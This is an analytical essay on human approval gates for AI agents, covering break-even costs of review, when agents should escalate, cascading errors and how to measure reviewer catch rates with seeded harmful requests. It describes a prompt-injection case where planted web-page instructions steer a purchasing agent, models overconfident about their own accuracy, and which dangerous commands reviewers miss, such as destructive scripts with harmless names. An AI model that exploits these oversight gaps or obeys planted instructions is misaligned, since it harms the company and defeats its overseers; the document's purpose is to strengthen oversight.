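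According to SPC for Excel, Deming's "no inspection" still meant inspecting enough to know that a supplier's process remains in control. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, suggests a simpler method for very reliable suppliers. When defects are rare enough, a single one is good evidence that something has changed, so the factory inspects every unit until the supplier fixes the cause. A company could likewise let its agents act without approval, then require approval again after any harmful action. That is sensible for accidents costing $50,000, but it would not prevent the $3.2 million accident if that one happened first.

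Baudin accepts Deming's logic but points out that the cost of letting a defect through is hard to estimate, because most of it is damage to the company's reputation. L is hard to estimate for the same reason, and the example company's $50,000 doesn't include reputational damage.

Temporary gates can also last a long time. The method is meant to improve the process until inspection can stop, but Papadakis describes several manufacturers that still hadn't reached that point after a long period and had to keep inspecting every part indefinitely.

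### When the actions differ

The 80 irreversible actions do not all have the same expected loss. Suppose eight of them, such as changes to live databases, have an expected loss of $160 each, and the other 72, mostly emails, have an expected loss of $10 each. The total is still $2,000 a day, and the average is still $25 per action.

| Actions reviewed | Net result per day at 13.6% | Net result per day at 39.4% |
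|---|---|---|
| All 80 | −$240 | +$276 |
| Only the eight riskiest | +$123 | +$453 |
| Only the other 72 | −$363 | −$177 |

Reviewing only the eight riskiest actions saves more than it costs, even with the poor reviewers. With the good reviewers, the net saving is larger than from reviewing all 80, because each of the other 72 reviews costs $6.40 and prevents $3.94 of loss. So Deming's rule still applies, but to each group of similar actions separately. A company that applies it to the overall average can easily end up reviewing everything or nothing when it should review a tenth of the actions.

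*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a study of when an environmental classifier should pass cases to a reviewer, proves the general version. With time for only k reviews, the cheapest policy is to review the k cases with the largest expected saving, after allowing for the reviewer's mistakes, and to stop early if the expected saving on the next case is zero or less. Each additional review is worth no more than the one before it. The paper also predicted that a reviewer would have to be about 93% accurate for passing on cases to beat full automation, and in the experiment the crossover came between 90% and 95%.

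Reviewers who know the costs may not find this middle course by themselves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test in which one Claude model reviewed AI-written drafts in 540 separate sessions. In 96% of the reviews, the model looked up either none or all of the nine items it could have checked. It switched from checking nothing to checking everything when the error rate rose from 2% to 5%, close to the break-even point implied by the figures in its instructions. At 5%, where a full check took 27 minutes and skipping it would lose an expected 30, 54% of the reviews were full checks. Partial checks had value in this test, so checking all or nothing was not the best policy. The result is not direct evidence about human reviewers, but it is still a reason to decide in advance which actions need a full review rather than leave that to the reviewer.

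### Letting the agent decide when to ask

An agent could in principle do this sorting itself, by asking for approval only when it is unsure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out when it should. If the agent acts and is wrong, the organisation pays an error cost. If it escalates, meaning that it hands the decision to a person, the organisation pays for that person's labour. An agent with a probability q of being right has an expected error cost of (1 − q) times the cost of an error, so it should escalate when labour costs less than that. Rearranged, it should escalate when

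q < 1 − (labour cost / error cost).

An agent should escalate an action to a human when q, its probability of being right, is below 1 minus the ratio of the labour cost of review to the cost of an error. This is provably the only threshold that minimises expected cost, provided the agent estimates q accurately. For example, if an error costs four times as much as the labour, the agent should escalate whenever it is less than 75% sure.

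They then tested eight models from four families, including versions of GPT-5, Llama and Qwen. The tasks came from recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether people judged a comment toxic. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. Most prompts included a hint stating how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases. The researchers used these hints to vary the model's apparent chance of being right and see when it began to escalate less than half the time.

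These implicit thresholds ran from about 54%, for GPT-5-mini and the smaller Qwen model, to over 90% for four of the others. A model with a low threshold is less inclined to escalate, although the paper's introduction says the opposite. Two models from the same family could differ by 38 percentage points, and size did not predict which would escalate more. So choosing a model also meant choosing how often to involve a person, though buyers would not have known this.

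Without the hint, models were overconfident about their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%.

Stating the costs in the prompt helped some models. GPT-5-mini went from making the right choice 65% of the time to 87% when it was given the costs and more room to reason. A Qwen model that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained to calculate expected costs got almost every decision right, including on a type of task it had not trained on. A model can learn the formula fairly easily, but estimating its own error rate is harder. When they removed the accuracy hint, the Qwen model made up an accuracy figure, usually too high, and calculated correctly from that figure. At a cost ratio of four, it then chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

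This matters much more for irreversible actions. The training used cost ratios from 2 to 50, while the example company's ratio is over 8,000, which puts the threshold at 1 − 6/50,000, or 99.988%. Its agents are right 99.95% of the time, so they should escalate, but to decide that from its own confidence, an agent would have to distinguish 99.95% from 99.99%. These results don't suggest that any model can do that. None of the eight models is a leading one now. Newer models may estimate their accuracy better, but they would have to be better by orders of magnitude. A rule based on the type of action, with error rates from the company's own records, is a safer basis for a gate than the agent's confidence.

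The theorem also assumes that the human is always right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju define the correct answer as whatever the person prefers, so the only cost of escalating a decision is labour. The threshold is lower with a realistic reviewer. With a catch rate of 39.4% and the usual rate of false refusals, it falls to 99.97%, and the company's agents should still escalate. With a catch rate of 13.6%, it falls to 99.91%, and the agents should act without asking.

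### When one error leads to others

All of this treats accidents as separate events, but an agent that makes one mistake may build on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that reads a supplier's web page containing planted instructions to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent then places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page would have placed one bad order.

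Their model lets a company review only some of its agent's actions. If a is the share that goes ahead without review, c is the cost of a review and h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action before any spreading, the average cost per action is

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa).

The number β measures how strongly errors spread. If it is zero, the formula reduces to Deming's rule, and the best choice is to review everything or nothing. With β above zero, each unreviewed action makes the others more dangerous, so the cost of skipping reviews rises faster and faster. To find the cheapest share, set the slope of T to zero:

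−c + h + 2βha = 0, so a = (c − h) / 2βh.

That matches the formula in the book. If the formula gives a value between 0 and 1, the company should review some actions and allow the rest without review. If h is greater than c, the value is negative and the company should review every action.

One of the worked examples is wrong, though. With β at 1.5 and harm equal to a third of the review cost, the book has 78% of actions going unreviewed. The formula gives 67%, so the company should review a third of its actions and not the fifth that the book recommends. (A harm of 0.3 times the review cost would produce 78%, so this is probably a matter of rounding.)

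Darapaneni and colleagues also conclude that full autonomy is never the cheapest choice once errors spread, but their formula contradicts this when harm is low enough. If h is less than c / (1 + 2β), which is a quarter of the review cost when β is 1.5, the best value of a is above 1, so reviewing nothing is cheapest. Most file edits presumably fall below this threshold.

A more serious problem is that reviewers in this model never miss a harmful action. If real reviewers catch only a share d of the harmful actions they review, it takes 1/d real reviews to do the work of one perfect review, so c/d replaces c. The formula then gives the share of actions that remain unprotected, either because nobody reviewed them or because the reviewer would have missed the problem. That share can't fall below 1 − d, even if the company reviews every action.

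For the example company, β stays at 1.5 and h is set at $10 so that an action still costs $25 on average when nobody reviews anything. With false refusals included, reviewing nothing is cheapest if reviewers catch less than about 16% of harmful actions, and reviewing everything is cheapest if they catch more than about 19%. Partial review is cheapest only between those two rates. The advice for reviewers who catch 13.6% or 39.4% is the same as before, but the catch rate at which review starts to pay falls from 25.6% because stopping one error also stops those that would have followed.

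Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that no one has estimated the model's parameters, and they made up the value of 1.5 for β to show the shape of the curve. The model also treats all actions as interchangeable, but in their purchasing example it matters a great deal which order a person reviews. Someone who looked carefully at the first overpriced order could have prevented the other 39.

The book also suggests an upper limit on spending, based on a result by the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb. They showed that under certain assumptions the best investment in information security never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. For the example company that would be about $740 a day, more than the $512 that review costs. But the result assumes that each extra dollar of protection brings a smaller return, which may not be true of a single approval gate. The break-even formula is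 a better guide. A reviewer who cost $12 per action and caught 90% of harmful actions would exceed the limit, at 48% of the expected loss, but still leave the company $10.50 better off per action on average.

### The option value of waiting

An older argument for caution about irreversible choices comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land whose development nobody could undo and whose value in its natural state was uncertain. Building now gives up the chance to learn what the land is worth before deciding whether to develop it. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines quasi-option value as the increase in expected benefits from waiting. In the 1990s, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck argued similarly that a firm that commits money it can't recover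 also loses the option of waiting for better information, and should count that loss as part of the investment's cost.

Suppose an agent at the example company proposes deleting an old archive. Storage costs $20 a month, so deletion would save $240 over the next year. There is a 10% chance that auditors will ask for the archive, in which case losing it would cost $2,000. The expected loss is $200, so deleting the archive today is worth $40 on average and passes the ordinary test.

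But suppose the auditors will announce within a month what they need. If the company waits, it pays for one more month of storage. There is then a 90% chance that it can safely delete the archive and save the remaining $220, and a 10% chance that it keeps the archive. Waiting is worth 0.9 × $220, or $198, compared with $40 for deleting now. Approving the deletion today would be a mistake, even though it has a positive expected value.

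The OECD chapter lists three conditions for this kind of gain: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. Without the auditors' announcement, waiting a month is worth only $20, because the company pays for the storage and then faces the same gamble. If the company could restore a deleted archive cheaply, it could delete the archive today and restore it on request. A reviewer who is unsure about a deletion should therefore ask what the company will learn by next week. If it will learn nothing, holding the request only adds to the cost.

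Economists define option value in two slightly different ways. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) shows that Arrow and Fisher's version is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait. For the archive, that is $198 − $20, or $178. Dixit and Pindyck's version is the net value of waiting when learning is possible, which is $198 − $40, or $158. The $20 difference is the cost of the month's storage.

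Option value adds less to the break-even formula than it may seem to, because the formula already counts what the company learns from the reviewer. Pausing an action for human review is a way of waiting for information, and that information is worth dpL − (1 − p)fw. Adding a separate premium for irreversibility would count the same benefit twice. Option value adds something new only when more information will arrive after the review, as it does with the auditors.

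*Metis AI* (2026), a paper about tasks that resist automation, goes much further, arguing that AI systems which maximise expected value will systematically undervalue the ability to change course, and that this way of deciding breaks down when a single irreversible action spreads through an institution. The risk is real for an agent that considers only whether to act now or never, but the cause is the missing option to wait, not the maximising of expected value. The calculation for the archive used expected values throughout and favoured waiting because waiting was one of the options. An agent or a reviewer that can only approve or refuse doesn't have that option.

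Few researchers have measured how large option values are in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified preserving more forest but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right. The same is probably true of approval gates, where the ordinary quantities are p, L and d. The example company can estimate p and L from its own records, but it won't know whether its reviewers' catch rate is closer to 13.6% or 39.4% until it tests them.

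## Measuring how often reviewers catch harmful actions

The easiest figure to take from an approval gate's log is the approval rate, the share of requests that reviewers allow, but it is almost useless for estimating the catch rate. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click without reading. That may be true, but a flawless reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if that share were harmless. A reviewer who refused 3% of requests at random would have the same approval rate but would catch, on average, only 3% of the harmful ones.

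Anthropic also compares commands with plans. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, so they are willing to say no. But a plan gives them much more to disagree with than a single command does, and most objections to a plan probably have nothing to do with danger. The comparison suggests that people read plans more carefully, although it doesn't measure how many dangerous commands they approve.

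At the example company, one action in 2,000 is harmful, and reviewers refuse 1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers would approve 98.95% of requests if they caught every harmful action and 98.99% if they caught 13.6% of them. The difference is one refusal in a month's 2,400 requests, but it is worth $1,728 a day.

### The trial with 1,053 testers

Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which requests were harmful, and the surest way to know is to plant them. Anthropic published a trial of this kind in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approval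 did no damage.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the dangerous command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The sampling error is about two percentage points either way. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At the example company, a 17% catch rate would prevent $340 of loss a day and a 5% rate would prevent $100. Review costs $512 a day there, so it would lose money even at the early-session rate.

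It's less clear how well the result applies to a real gate. The testers weren't working in their own codebases and had nothing to lose, so they had less reason to read carefully than a developer whose customers depend on the database. They also saw the dangerous command among dozens of routine prompts, while the example company's reviewers see only the 80 irreversible actions of its 10,000 actions, which should make it easier to pay attention to each one. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and the planted commands were obviously dangerous. The PocketOS request, which identified the volume only by a string of characters, would have been harder to catch.

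Each tester saw only one planted command, so the trial can't show how much the 13.6% catch rate varies from person to person. Every tester may have had about a one-in-seven chance of noticing the command. Or perhaps one tester in seven reads everything and would catch nearly any dangerous command, in which case a company could solve most of the problem by finding those people and making them its reviewers.

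The fall from 17% to 5% is also ambiguous. Testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have contained more careless people as well as more tired ones. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers got that far, or whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point.

Anthropic published the trial to support its switch to an automated reviewer, which it also sells and which blocked 89% of the same commands. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful about generalising from the result, but not to doubt the count of 143. Anthropic still advises keeping human review for sensitive operations, which suggests it expects people to catch more than 13.6% of the dangerous ones.

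### Approval tests with more harmful requests

People did much better in a smaller test of approval. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The 34 people in one group had to approve or refuse each of the agent's 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old work timesheet, went beyond what the user had asked for.

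The group blocked 59.6% of the seven unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required. If the example company's reviewers did the same, their false refusals would cost $2.36 per action instead of the original example's $0.40, but the gate would still save about $523 a day.

Not every unrequested action counted in those figures is harmful. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was a reasonable choice. Excluding that call, participants blocked 67.6% of the remaining unrequested actions. The closest match to an irreversible action was the permanent deletion, which 22 participants refused and 12 approved.

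A browser game provides data on far more decisions, but under looser conditions. Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure, knowing that some are threats. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, reports that the average player caught 66.3% of the threats, based on more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. The author points out that the game is not an academic study and that about 34% of the commands were threats, far more than anyone sees at work.

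The game is more useful for comparing threats. Players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk, but 35% of those that read files outside the agent's task, such as stored passwords. They most often missed "npm run analyze" (64.7% of the time), which runs a script stored in the project. In the game, that script sent data to an outside server. The agent's history showed the script just above the prompt, but most players evidently read only the command.

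Players also refused a lot of harmless commands. They blocked 45% of requests to clear out a folder of generated files, a routine step that uses the same delete command as some of the real threats. And although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the harmless commands. A catch rate therefore needs a false refusal rate beside it. (Anthropic reports no false refusal rate for its testers.)

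### Reviewing an agent's finished work

The 39.4% in the break-even calculations comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study of people reviewing an agent's code. Each of the 36 participants was given six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a mistake that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect, a mistake that the checks did not detect. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

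Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39.4%). They recognised at least 30 (42%), which is a closer comparison for a reviewer at a gate, who only has to refuse an action, not repair anything.

In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers how sure they are would therefore do little to reveal their mistakes. Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 of those the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the example they had been given. In 35 tasks they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

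Participants took an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the rest. Some of the difference must be time spent fixing the defect after finding it, so participants wouldn't necessarily have caught the other defects by reading for five more minutes. The average over all 71 tasks was about 7.8 minutes, but the example company pays for only three minutes per review. If reviewers needed 7.8 minutes to catch 39.4% of harmful actions, each review would cost about $14, including false refusals, and prevent $9.85 of loss. Review alone would be quicker, because participants spent part of the time instructing the agent and editing code, but a 39.4% catch rate in three minutes is probably optimistic.

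The share of defects resolved varied widely around the average, from 8% on one task to 75% on another. It was 16.7% for the six beginners, 39.1% for the 23 intermediate programmers and 57.1% for the seven advanced ones. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The share rose from 27.8% in the first three tasks to 51.4% in the last three, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions turned out.

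Reviewers may also catch more silent defects just after seeing a visible failure. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) in the task straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. The drop could mean that vigilance fades quickly, but the lower rate comes from only six people, and one more success would have doubled it. Over the whole experiment, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%). Dissanayake and colleagues reasonably call the evidence suggestive.

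None of this tests approval of destructive commands. Participants could run the code and try different inputs, but a reviewer can't safely run a deletion to see what it deletes. On the other hand, some dangerous commands are easy to recognise on sight, unlike a missing refund rule. The 39.4% is roughly what people achieve on subtle errors when they have the time and tools to investigate, so reviewers at an approval gate could do better or worse depending on the requests.

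*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better display helps reviewers, using three studies of an agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

The study began with the agent's existing display, a long record of its steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated the youth price because it couldn't find the real one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

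The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. But each design was tested on a different set of three questions, two of which the agent had answered wrongly, so some designs may have had easier questions. The checklist was the slowest, at about nine minutes per answer. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

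The final study compared the original display with a new interface built around the checklist. A new group of 12 participants judged eight answers each, four with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 72.9% with the old display and 77.1% with the new one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The detailed results imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. The whole gain came from correct answers, of which participants rejected two with the old display and none with the new one.

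The new interface did make people faster. The average time they took to correctly identify a wrong answer fell from 271 to 230 seconds. Across all answers, it saved an average of 12 seconds per answer, or about 32 cents at $100 an hour. It also made people more confident, most of all when they were mistaken. Their average confidence in wrong answers they had accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy. Still, a company that buys a better review screen shouldn't assume that its reviewers catch more harmful actions just because they are faster and more confident.

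### Catch rates when errors are rare

These results look less contradictory next to the frequency of errors in each test.

| Who checked what | How often errors appeared | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers approving commands | One planted command per session | 13.6% |
| Programmers reviewing an agent's code | Silent defects in a third of tasks | 39.4% |
| Technology workers judging an agent's answers | Half of the answers | 54% |
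| Members of the public approving an agent's actions | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |
| Players of an approval game | About a third of commands | 66.3% |

The only test in which errors were rare has by far the lowest catch rate. The people and tasks differ too much between tests to prove that rarity was the cause, but there is experimental evidence that reviewers' expectations matter. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 people, most of them professional developers, review code containing two security flaws. Participants told to focus on security were eight times as likely to detect the flaws. Adding a security checklist made no significant further difference, even when the researchers tailored it to those flaws.

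A reviewer handling all of the example company's requests would see a harmful one only about once every 25 days, so catch rates from tests full of errors are probably higher than the rate at its gate would be. The trial with 1,053 testers is closer to the gate in this respect, though not in others.

### Code inspectors, nurses and airport screeners

Other professions have measured how well checking works for much longer. In software, the best-known early example is Michael Fagan's 1976 study of formal inspections at IBM. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) reports that inspection accounted for 82% of the defects found in the product in that study. This figure leaves out defects that nobody ever found, so the true catch rate was presumably lower. Planted errors avoid this problem because the person who planted them knows the total.

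Later figures are mostly much lower. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) gives a median of 30% and a mean of 34% for inspections, with individual results ranging from 8.5% to 92.7%. The type of defect explains some of the spread. In one study in the survey, inspectors caught about 71% of errors in computation but only about 21% of errors in data. Modern code review is less formal than Fagan's method and may catch less. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues for replacing human inspection with agents, cites research at Microsoft that found reviews rarely caught deep errors in logic and were more useful for sharing knowledge.

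According to *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016), one person inspecting code alone would catch 20% to 40% of errors, while a team typically catches 60% to 80%. The team's rate is about what we would expect if its members caught errors independently. For example, if each person has a 30% chance of catching an error, three people together have a 1 − 0.7³ = 66% chance.

At the example company, adding a second reviewer would cost slightly more than it saves. If each reviewer independently catches 39.4% of harmful actions, the two together catch 63.3%. With an expected loss of $25 per action, the second review prevents another $5.97 of loss. For the riskiest actions, where the expected loss is $160, a second review would easily save more than it costs.

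But independence is hard to achieve. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses did the second check more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's words or actions influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. A systematic review described in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found insufficient evidence that double-checking led to fewer errors than single-checking.

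This probably applies directly to approval gates, since a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation first is in the second nurse's position. The recommended fix in hospitals is for the second nurse to work from the original order and look at the first nurse's check only afterwards. At a gate, the reviewer would read the original task, decide what action it calls for, and then compare that action with the one the agent requested.

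Hospitals also plant errors to test their staff. In the simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, 55% of participants noticed a documented allergy, 60% a mismatch between the name on the patient's wristband and the record, and 63% an expired drug. The median participant completed only one of the seven double-check steps. These were trained staff in a drug-safety exercise, so everyday rates could well be lower.

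Airports run covert tests in which testers try to carry concealed dummy weapons through a checkpoint. Screeners know that tests happen but not which passengers are testers, so the only way to do well is to screen everyone properly. A company can use the same method to test its reviewers, but it can't use airports' catch rates because governments usually keep the detailed results secret.

### How to measure a gate's catch rate

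A company can test its own gate with seeded errors, which are known harmful requests that it has made safe and placed among the real ones. Waiting for enough natural errors takes too long. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a 100-item sample with two defects, where missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The example company would need 144,000 irreversible actions, which would take almost five years, to see 72 harmful requests. If its reviewers caught a quarter of them, the other 54 would cost $2.7 million.

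The figure of 72 comes from the standard formula for estimating a proportion. To measure a catch rate d to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, the number of seeded errors needed is about

n = 1.96² × d(1 − d) / m².

For a catch rate of 25% and a margin of error of 10 percentage points, the required sample size is 3.84 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.01, or about 72. A margin of five points would require a sample four times as large.

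For the example company, 72 seeded errors are enough to settle most cases, because it only needs to know whether its reviewers' catch rate is above or below 25.6%. If they refuse 28 of the 72, the catch rate is between about 28% and 50%, and the gate saves more than it costs. If they refuse 10, the catch rate is between about 6% and 22%, and the gate loses money. If they refuse 18, the gate could lose or gain money, but the amount is fairly small, between a loss of $212 a day and a gain of $188.

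The 72 extra reviews cost $432 at $6 each. If an employee whose time costs $100 an hour takes half an hour to write each request, the whole test costs about $4,000, which is how much a gate with a 13.6% catch rate loses in 17 days.

Seeded requests have to be harmless even if everyone approves them. The safest approach, which Anthropic's vendor used, is to change only what the reviewer sees. Approving a seeded request should do nothing except record the decision in the log. Using a real command with a fake target is riskier because a typo could cause real damage. If the reviewer refuses the request, the system should immediately explain that it was a test so that nobody spends time investigating it.

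The harmful requests used to test reviewers should look real. Good sources are harmful requests that reviewers have already refused, the company's own past accidents, and public cases like PocketOS. Each request needs a plausible task and an explanation in the agent's usual style. It should appear on the screen reviewers normally use, because a catch rate measured with one display may not hold for another.

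Difficulty matters most, since a company could get almost any catch rate it liked by choosing easy or hard examples. Suppose the example company uses three kinds of request and gets these results:

| Seeded request | Number | Refused | Catch rate | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious, such as wiping the live customer database | 24 | 14 | 58% | 20% |
| Wrong target, such as deleting a live volume instead of a test one | 24 | 8 | 33% | 30% |
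| Hidden, such as a destructive script with a harmless name | 24 | 3 | 13% | 50% |

Reviewers refused 25 of the 72, or 35%, which would mean the gate earns $182 a day. But they did worst on the requests that account for half of the expected loss. Weighting each catch rate by its share of the loss gives 28%, and a gain of only $46 a day. The margin of error is still about 10 points, so the gate might be losing money. In its next round, the company should use more hidden requests, where better information is worth the most.

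The company should also vary the timing of seeded errors, placing some in the first hour of a shift and some near the end. It should assign the times at random so that fast and slow reviewers both get their share of each. Seventy-two errors are too few to measure precisely how much the catch rate declines over a shift. If reviewers caught 17% of 36 early errors and 5% of 36 late ones, they would refuse about six and two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test should still include late errors because an average taken only from fresh reviewers would be too high.

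The errors should also be spread out over time. Putting all 72 into one month would make harmful requests 60 times as common as they really are, and reviewers would soon start looking for them. Over six months, there would be one for every 200 real requests, which is still ten times the natural rate, so the test will probably overstate somewhat how often reviewers catch harmful actions. A longer test would reduce this bias, but the reviewers or the agent might change before it ended.

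A company should tell reviewers that it plants errors, but not when. Researchers sometimes keep the tests entirely secret. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) put deliberately wrong suggestions into a code-completion tool without warning the 55 students who used it, after a university ethics board had approved the deception. A company, however, has to keep working with the people it tests, and could lose their trust by testing them secretly. Announcing the tests may make reviewers more alert, which does no harm if the tests are permanent, but the measured catch rate no longer applies if they stop.

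*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting errors and suggests that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. It also warns that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers could reuse it for performance reviews, and that people may game the measure. Individual catch rates would also be too imprecise for ranking reviewers. If three reviewers share the 72 errors, each sees 24, and a catch rate of 25% would have a margin of error of about 17 points. Reviewers who fear a bad score can also protect themselves by refusing more requests, so the company should track false refusals over the same period, which is easy at about 24 a month.

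The company can't replace seeded errors with the timing data it already has. Hutchison and colleagues found only a weak negative correlation (−0.26) between how long students looked at suggestions and how many of the planted errors they accepted. Students who accepted more suggestions with a single keypress also accepted many more of the planted errors (a correlation of 0.73), but this is partly because someone who accepts nearly everything will accept the errors too. A sudden drop in review time is a good reason to run the next test early, as is a new agent, a new review screen or a change in the reviewing team.

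## Why reviewers start approving everything, and what helps

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate. It often ends in rubber-stamping, where the reviewer approves requests without examining them. Tiredness is only part of the explanation, because well-rested people also miss things that rarely appear and stop reading warnings that are nearly always wrong.

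### Long watches and rare targets

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could watch a screen reliably. The psychologist Norman Mackworth tested this by having people watch a pointer move round a blank dial, one step a second, for two hours. The pointer took a double step twelve times in each half hour, and the watchers had to press a key whenever they saw one. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and roughly a quarter in each half hour after that. Most of the decline came within the first hour, so a break after two hours would have come too late to prevent it.

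An approval request stays on the screen until someone answers it, so a reviewer has more time than Mackworth's watchers did, but their mind can still wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

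Rarity makes people miss more targets even when they have just started looking. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

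Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. With the radiologists' consent, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 mammography cases, half of them with cancer, into a hospital's normal workload over many months (Wolfe, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, 2016). The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, but only 12% when they read the 100 cases as a set (*Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*).

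Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People remained about as good at telling a target from a harmless object, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one, so they became much readier to answer "nothing there". Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so the published average is probably too high, but nearly all the results show a shift in the same direction.

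Most of those studies used targets that appeared 2% to 5% of the time. At the example company, one request in 2,000 (0.05%) is harmful. The closest data come from a phone game in which players inspect simulated luggage. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

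Reading a command is a different task from searching a picture, so I would not carry any of these percentages over to a gate.

 The direction of the shift matters more than its size, because it is the wrong direction for the example company. Once a reviewer has read a request, only two costs are still at stake: $40 for refusing a harmless action and $50,000 for allowing a harmful one. If q is the probability that this particular action is harmful, refusing is cheaper when

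q × $50,000 > (1 − q) × $40,

which works out at q > 0.08%, or about 1 in 1,250. The average request already has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being harmful. A request therefore has to look only 1.6 times as risky as the average one to deserve a refusal, so a mild doubt is enough. Someone who has seen nothing but harmless requests for weeks will probably want a good deal more than that.

### Warnings that are nearly always wrong

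Hospitals have seen people click past warnings for decades. Prescribing software alerts doctors to allergies, drug interactions and doubtful doses, and a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. Many of those overrides were correct, because many of the alerts were irrelevant to the patient, but doctors can override relevant alerts too.

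Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians using records of the alerts they received. For each additional reminder during a patient's visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated earlier ones. Workload alone made no difference, and acceptance of newly introduced alerts didn't decline over time. For designers of review gates, this suggests that the number of repetitive prompts is more of a problem than long hours.

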